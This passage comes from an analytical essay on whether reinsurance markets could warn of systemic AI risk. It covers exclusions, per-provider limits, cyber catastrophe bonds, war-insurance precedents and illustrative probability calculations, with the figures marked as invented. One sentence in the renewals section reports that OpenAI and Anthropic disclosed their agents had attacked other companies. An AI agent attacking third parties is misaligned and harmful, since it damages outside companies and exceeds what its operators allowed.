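Brokers describe a similar gap. *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* (Bolivar) reports the broker's view that existing methods struggle to model losses from a flaw in a widely used AI system. A report by the reinsurance broker Lockton Re found a widening gap between what policies are meant to cover and what they do cover once customers use AI. Araullo (2026) covers that report in *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns*, a headline that presents reinsurers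 as behind on the problem. Lockton Re wrote the report with Armilla, which sells AI insurance and gains if others look slow. But the reinsurers Swiss Re and Greenlight Re help back Armilla's policies, so some reinsurers are still moving into AI risk.

Howden Re's *AI liability in casualty* (2026) points out that the same AI loss could also fall under any of several kinds of policy. A reinsurer's cyber underwriters may know how much they could lose if a provider fails, but not how much their colleagues in liability could lose.

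Whether a reinsurer notices rising AI claims also depends on the type of contract. Under a quota share, the reinsurer takes a fixed share of an insurer's premiums and claims. If it takes half and the insurer's AI claims rise from $10 million to $20 million, the reinsurer's bill rises from $5 million to $10 million, and it will notice. Under a stop-loss contract, the reinsurer pays only when the insurer's total claims pass a threshold, say $100 million. If the total stays below that, the same increase costs the reinsurer nothing, and it may never hear of it.

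Insurers are moving some of their cyber budgets towards stop-loss contracts, the reinsurer Coalition Re said in Intelligent Insurer's *AI uncertainty isn't fuelling cyber reinsurance demand just yet* (2026). If that continues, reinsurers will learn less from small claims. But the trend could reverse, because some insurers are considering passing a larger share of their cyber business to reinsurers, according to Anthony Cordonnier of the broker Marsh Re in Musselwhite's *Cyber reinsurance buyers willing to explore higher cessions at Jan 1 renewals* (2026).

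The argument that a shortage of reinsurance would warn of systemic AI risk is strongest for cyber attacks that use AI, because reinsurers already carry much of that risk and insurers name it in their policies. It is weakest for the mistakes of AI systems, most of which fall under liability policies that don't mention AI.

### Reinsurance before the liability crisis

The best historical evidence that a reinsurance shortage can give early warning comes from the 1980s. *Reinsurance and the Liability Insurance Crisis* (Berger, Cummins and Tennyson, 1992) documented large shocks to the supply of reinsurance early in that decade, followed by disruptions to its price and availability. General liability premiums jumped later, in 1985 and 1986. The paper's statistical analysis of liability insurers' profits supported the view that the trouble in reinsurance played an important part in the liability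 insurance crisis.

The order of events in pollution insurance was similar. London reinsurers had pulled out by the end of 1984, more than a year before ISO extended its exclusion to sudden pollution.

However, if reinsurers helped cause the crisis by cutting back and forcing insurers to charge more, the shortage of reinsurance predicted only a shortage of insurance. A city treasurer who watched the reinsurance market in 1984 would have had useful warning that the city's own insurance was about to become difficult to renew. But most of the harm behind the claims had already happened, under policies that insurers had sold years before, so the warning would have come too late to prevent it.

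That kind of warning could still be useful for AI. If claims over bad advice or biased decisions build up slowly, a retreat by reinsurers might be a sign that insurers owe more on old policies than they have admitted. A retreat would be a much less useful warning of a sudden failure. In the closest precedent, September 11, reinsurers withdrew only after the attacks.

### War insurance for ships

Insurance against war damage to ships offers a test with exact dates. The Joint War Committee, a group of underwriters from Lloyd's and other London insurers, publishes a list of waters it considers dangerous. Underwriters watch the list closely when they set premiums (Saul, 2022, *London Marine Insurers Add Russian, Ukrainian Waters to High Risk List*).

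The Joint War Committee's *Hull War, Piracy, Terrorism and Related Perils Listed Areas* (2022), a circular dated February 15, added Ukrainian and Russian waters in the Black Sea and the Sea of Azov to the committee's listed areas. Russia invaded Ukraine nine days later. On the morning of the invasion, S&P Global (2022) reported that Russia had closed the Sea of Azov to shipping and that the listing had already raised premiums.

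This was a real warning, even though everyone could already see that Russia had massed troops near the border. The underwriters added their judgement when the signs conflicted. Interfax's *Russian, Ukrainian waters in Black, Azov seas included on list* quoted a source in the Russian insurance market who said the committee had acted "in spite of the start of a detente". London P&I Club's *Ukraine* (2022), a notice from a shipowners' mutual insurer, called the listing a precaution. The underwriters had their own money at stake, and they correctly took the threat more seriously than Russia's reassurances.

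In 2026 marine insurers reacted after the American and Israeli attack on Iran, which began on February 28 (Maritime Cyprus 2026). On March 1 the Norwegian insurer Skuld cancelled its war cover in the Gulf and said that reinsurers would soon withdraw capacity (Argus Media 2026, *Skuld, NorthStandard cancel some Mideast cover*). On March 3 the Joint War Committee added the waters around Bahrain, Djibouti, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar to its list of high-risk areas. By then Gulf war premiums had risen fivefold in about a week, according to Maritime Professional. Reinsurers of another mutual, the UK P&I Club, gave 24 hours' notice that they would stop covering passage through the Strait of Hormuz from March 12 (Beveridge 2026, *Extension of Cover for War Liabilities in the Persian/Arabian Gulf*).

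Parts of the Gulf were on the committee's list before the war, but a shipowner can't use a warning that stays in place for years to decide when to turn back.

Insurers can anticipate and react to war more easily than AI failure. Armies usually assemble in view of satellites, but a defect in a widely used AI model may be invisible until it causes harm. War insurers can also react within days, while most reinsurance contracts run for a year. A reinsurer alarmed by Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 could change contracts that renewed in the summer, but would have to wait almost nine months to change those that renewed in January.

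### Shortages with other causes

Reinsurers often cut back for reasons unrelated to the risk in question. Froot and O'Connell found that hurricane losses made earthquake cover more expensive. The 2022 squeeze is a good recent example because underwriting barely contributed to it (S&P Global Ratings' *Global Reinsurance Sector View 2026* (2026) gives the results of a group of large reinsurers).

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
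|---|---|---|---|
| Combined ratio | 96.3% | 96.1% | 89.8% |
| Part of it due to natural catastrophes | 9.0 points | 8.9 points | 4.5 points |
| Return on equity | 8.7% | 3.0% | 22.6% |

Reinsurers made a small underwriting profit in both 2021 and 2022, and catastrophes cost them the same share of premiums in each year. Their overall results were worse in 2022 mostly because their bonds fell in value. They then raised prices sharply for 2023, and their profits recovered.

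OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, a month before those January renewals, so anyone watching reinsurance for signs of AI risk would have seen a plausible but false alarm.

Plentiful reinsurance is equally hard to interpret. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Reinsurers Pivot to Data and AI Strategies*, an opinion article by a technology executive, puts reinsurance capital at a record $785 billion at the end of 2025. Insurance Business' *Reinsurers enter 2027 renewals with record capital* (2026) cites Aon's estimate of $790 billion at March 31, 2026, and Gallagher Re's narrower measure of nearly $688 billion at mid-year.

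Reinsurers have accumulated this money for reasons that don't depend on what anyone thinks about AI. They have had good years, with a return on equity of 19.9% in the first half of 2026, the second-best first half in a decade. Natural catastrophes cost insurers about $42 billion in those six months, against a ten-year average of $50 billion. S&P Global Ratings adds that outside investors like insurance because its losses seldom coincide with falls in financial markets.

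A retreat from AI could easily go unnoticed in totals this large. Gallagher Re's measure grew 5%, or about $33 billion, in half a year. If reinsurers had moved $20 billion of capital away from AI-exposed business in those months, the total would still have reached a record.

People would be most tempted to blame AI for a cutback in liability reinsurance, because most silent AI cover is in liability policies. But some reinsurers are already cutting back there for other reasons. According to the rating agency Fitch, as reported by Carrier Management, traditional reinsurers have reduced their casualty business because they are still adding to reserves for policies sold between 2014 and 2019 and because rising court awards keep increasing claims. Investors' money has more than filled the gap. Insurance Insider expects AI claims to surface gradually in these lines, which are already under strain,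 so even reinsurers may find it hard to tell how much of the deterioration is due to AI.

### When one reinsurer leaves

The ten largest cyber reinsurers hold about 87% of the market, according to Howden Re. One of them could therefore create a noticeable shortage by leaving, perhaps because of a merger, a new chief executive or a bad year in property insurance.

Suppose each of the ten has a 3% chance each year of cutting back sharply for reasons of its own, and that these decisions are independent. The chance that at least one cuts back in a given year is then 26%, so an observer who treated every cutback as a warning would raise a false alarm about once every four years. If the observer waited until two had cut back in the same year, false alarms would fall to about 3.5% of years.

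Real reinsurers are not independent, because they hold similar bonds, cover the same hurricanes and watch one another. Two might well pull back together for a reason unrelated to AI. Counting companies is still better than measuring total capacity. Because there are so few reinsurers, a regulator that wanted to know how much they could lose from an AI provider's failure could learn most of the answer for cyber by asking ten companies.

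### What a shortage would be worth as a warning

The value of a warning depends on how often it precedes a disaster and how often it appears without one. The figures below are invented because there has been no systemic AI loss to calculate them from.

Suppose a systemic AI loss has a 2% chance of happening in any year. Suppose also that a shortage of reinsurance precedes 60% of such losses and occurs in 15% of other years. Over 1,000 years there would be 20 systemic losses, and a shortage would precede 12 of them. In the other 980 years there would be 147 shortages. So an observer would see 159 shortages, and a loss would follow 12 of them:

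chance of a loss after a shortage = 12 ÷ 159 ≈ 7.5%

A shortage of reinsurance nearly quadruples the estimated probability of a systemic AI loss that year, from 2% to about 7.6%, but more than nine in ten such warnings would be false. The warning may still be useful. If the loss would cost $50 billion, the expected cost for the year rises from $1 billion to about $3.8 billion. That increase easily justifies asking reinsurers why they are cutting back, but it would be a poor reason to stop companies from using AI.

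The result depends heavily on how the observer defines a shortage.

| Signal (all figures invented) | How often it precedes a systemic loss | How often it occurs in other years | Chance of a loss after the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| General shortage of reinsurance | 60% | 15% | 7.5% |
| Any year of rising property insurance prices | 60% | 50% | 2.4% |
| Shortage of AI reinsurance alone | 40% | 3% | 21% |
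| Any shortage, if reinsurers have no foresight | 15% | 15% | 2% |

Property insurance prices have risen in roughly half the years since 2000, so a hard market alone would be nearly useless as a warning of systemic AI risk. A shortage confined to AI cover would precede fewer disasters, but it would be much stronger evidence of that risk when it occurred.

The absence of a shortage would be reassuring only if reinsurers usually anticipated systemic losses and cut back beforehand. With the figures for a general shortage, a year without one lowers the chance of a loss from 2% to about 1%. But reinsurers with surplus capital may keep selling even when they are worried. If a shortage preceded only 10% of systemic losses and occurred in 5% of other years, a year without one would lower the chance only to 1.9%.

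People could also mistake a successful warning for a false one. If reinsurers withdrew, and insurers then made customers spread their business among several AI providers, a provider might fail without causing a systemic loss. There would have been a shortage but no systemic loss, much as insurers excluded year 2000 failures and no systemic loss followed.

### Signals that name AI

A slump in bond prices can make every kind of reinsurance scarce, but it would not lead a reinsurer to write a clause about AI. Contract changes that mention AI are therefore better evidence of systemic AI risk than changes in total capacity.

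Exclusions in reinsurance contracts are the most direct of these. An insurer that passes half its claims to a reinsurer and expects to pay $100 million for AI failures would bear $50 million itself. If the reinsurer excluded AI, the insurer would bear all $100 million and would have a strong reason to exclude AI from its own policies as they came up for renewal. Reinsurers' exclusions could therefore appear several months before exclusions became widespread in customers' policies.

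The law firm DAC Beachcroft thinks reinsurers may try to exclude AI risks or attach conditions to them, according to Reinsurance News. There is little sign yet that they do so routinely. Insurance Insider's sources said in June that they seldom saw insurers or reinsurers use the American exclusions. David Powell of the Lloyd's Market Association, which drafts model clauses for the London market, said the association was waiting for someone in the market to ask for an AI clause.

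Lloyd's Market Association bulletins from June to September 2026, including *Updated ACOD Clauses Published* (2026), list new clauses on occupational disease, terrorism, liability reinsurance and fees for passing through the Strait of Hormuz, but none on AI reinsurance. The Hormuz clause suggests that the association can respond quickly when underwriters want a new clause. An AI clause for reinsurance would therefore be meaningful, and it would be public, unlike the contracts themselves. But it might only clarify vague wording, so it would matter whether reinsurers used it.

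**Limits per AI provider** would be even more informative because they would separate the risk of shared failure from AI risk in general. The reinsurer in the opening example could cap its payout for the failure of any one provider at $500 million. If it cut the cap to $200 million at the next renewal while selling as much hurricane cover as before, a lack of capital would be very unlikely to explain the cut. No reinsurer appears to publish such a limit, and many could not enforce one without knowing which provider each customer used.

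Models of AI catastrophes could estimate how much a provider's failure would cost the whole market. Trout and colleagues want Lloyd's, regulators and modelling firms to commission such models. If several firms built them, reinsurers could check one against another, as they increasingly do for natural disasters. Green (2026) reports in *Reinsurers face 10%+ cuts on Jan. 1* that alternative catastrophe models are becoming easier to use.

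But a model's estimate can change without any change in the risk. Froot (1999), in *The Market for Catastrophe Risk*, reports that the modelling firm AIR's estimate of the expected hurricane loss on bonds issued for the American insurer USAA fell from 0.63% of the money at risk in 1997 to 0.44% in 1999. By AIR's 1997 model, USAA's exposure had grown slightly, and the fall came mainly from changes in how AIR simulated storms and damage. Early models of AI risk will probably change far more from one version to the next, so a falling estimate might only mean that the model had improved or got worse.

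Cordonnier says Marsh Re is also developing a contract that would cover losses from one AI event across all of an insurer's policies, to deal with unclear wording. If reinsurers sold it, its price would be the closest thing to a market estimate of systemic AI risk.

### Cyber catastrophe bonds

Catastrophe bonds have an advantage as a signal because their terms separate the estimated risk from its price. A modelling firm estimates investors' expected loss, and the yield shows the return they demand for bearing that risk.

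USAA's bonds show why the gap between the two figures should be interpreted with care. In 1997 they covered 80% of the company's losses between $1 billion and $1.5 billion from a single hurricane. AIR estimated a 0.97% yearly chance that losses would reach the bottom of that range and an expected loss of 0.63%. Investors received 5.76% above the usual interest rate, or 9.1 times the expected loss. The multiple was still about eight in the next two years.

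Of the several explanations Froot considered, he favoured the difficulty of bringing capital into the market, combined with the power of a few large reinsurers to keep prices high. He did not think investors believed that hurricanes were nine times as likely as AIR estimated. As an example of reinsurers' power, a Berkshire Hathaway company undercut a planned California earthquake bond in 1996 by selling reinsurance at 6.3 times the expected loss. Berkshire's market value rose by almost $300 million after the announcement, which suggests that shareholders thought the price was generous to the company.

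A high yield on a cyber bond would therefore show little by itself, but a change in its yield relative to other catastrophe bonds would show more. Suppose a hurricane bond and a cyber bond each have an expected loss of 2%, and pay 6% and 9% above the usual interest rate. If a bad hurricane season made investors' money scarce, both might rise by three points, and the cyber bond would still pay three points more. If investors instead became afraid of attacks that use AI, the cyber bond might rise to 12% while the hurricane bond stayed at 6%. The extra three points would then reflect something investors had learned about cyber risk.

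There are too few cyber bonds to make the comparison reliable. The first appeared in 2023. By mid-July 2026, S&P Global Ratings had counted only one new issue that year, a $35 million bond from the reinsurer Hannover Re that pays out after a major cloud outage. Cyber bonds made up 1.3% of the catastrophe bond market and 0.19% of the year's new issues. AXIS and Swiss Re did not renew theirs.

S&P Global Ratings attributes that decline mainly to cheap ordinary reinsurance, which leaves insurers little reason to issue bonds, so someone looking for a warning could easily misread it. Investors are cautious too, because cyber claims can develop slowly and tie up their money long after an event. Cordonnier thinks bonds that combine cyber with natural disasters would appeal to them more, but a combined bond would be a poorer signal because its yield would reflect both risks.

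The existing bonds also cover only part of systemic AI risk. An outage at a cloud company could bring down many AI systems, but no cloud bond would pay for losses from a flawed model that gave bad advice to the customers of thousands of firms.

| Signal | What a warning would look like | What else could produce it | At the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI clauses in reinsurance | Many reinsurers exclude AI or cap it | Lawyers tidying up wording | Seldom seen; no London model clause |
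| Limits per AI provider | Limits fall while other cover stays plentiful | Better data on customers' providers | None published |
| AI catastrophe models | Estimated cost of a provider's failure rises | A change of method | Mostly still to be built |
| Cyber bond yields | Yields rise relative to those on hurricane bonds | Too few investors or too few bonds | One small new bond by July |

### The January 2027 renewals

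The January 2027 renewals will be the first since Mythos and since OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had attacked other companies. If reinsurers were going to cut back their cover because of AI, this would be a natural time.

The latest reports all suggest that reinsurance is plentiful. In November Green reported that reinsurers faced price cuts of 10% or more. Gallagher Re said in September that reinsurers were offering more cover than insurers wanted to buy. Insurance Business' *Reinsurance renewals set to soften further, Moody's warns* describes a survey of 40 insurers in which more respondents than a year earlier expected property reinsurance to get cheaper. Jimenez-Sanchez (2026) reported that Fitch expected property-catastrophe prices to keep falling unless a major loss occurred in the second half of the year. S&P Global Ratings thinks the price cuts could match those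 of 2026 even if large losses use up reinsurers' yearly budgets for such losses.

Cyber reinsurance is plentiful too. Cordonnier saw "no obvious signs of capacity pulling back" in September, though as a broker he has a reason to sound encouraging. But reinsurers are now examining contracts more closely. He said the time attackers need to start exploiting a newly found flaw had fallen from 745 days in 2020 to hours in 2026, so he expected more attention to how contracts define a single event.

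How a reinsurance contract defines an event can determine who pays. Suppose a contract covers claims above $100 million from any one event, and attackers use AI to find the same flaw in three programs within a week. Each attack costs the insurer $80 million. The reinsurer pays $140 million if the contract treats the attacks as one event, and nothing if it treats them as three. A reinsurer worried about AI could therefore reduce its exposure a great deal by changing the definition, without cutting its advertised capacity.

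Howden Re expects more primary insurers to add AI exclusions to general liability policies on January 1. If reinsurers also began to insist on AI exclusions, that would be stronger evidence that they were worried about AI risk than if they did so in a hard market. Prices are falling and reinsurers are competing for business, so one that refuses AI risk is likely to lose customers and would probably refuse only if it were seriously worried. We would learn much less if reinsurers didn't insist on exclusions, because the same competition gives even a worried reinsurer a reason to accept AI risk.
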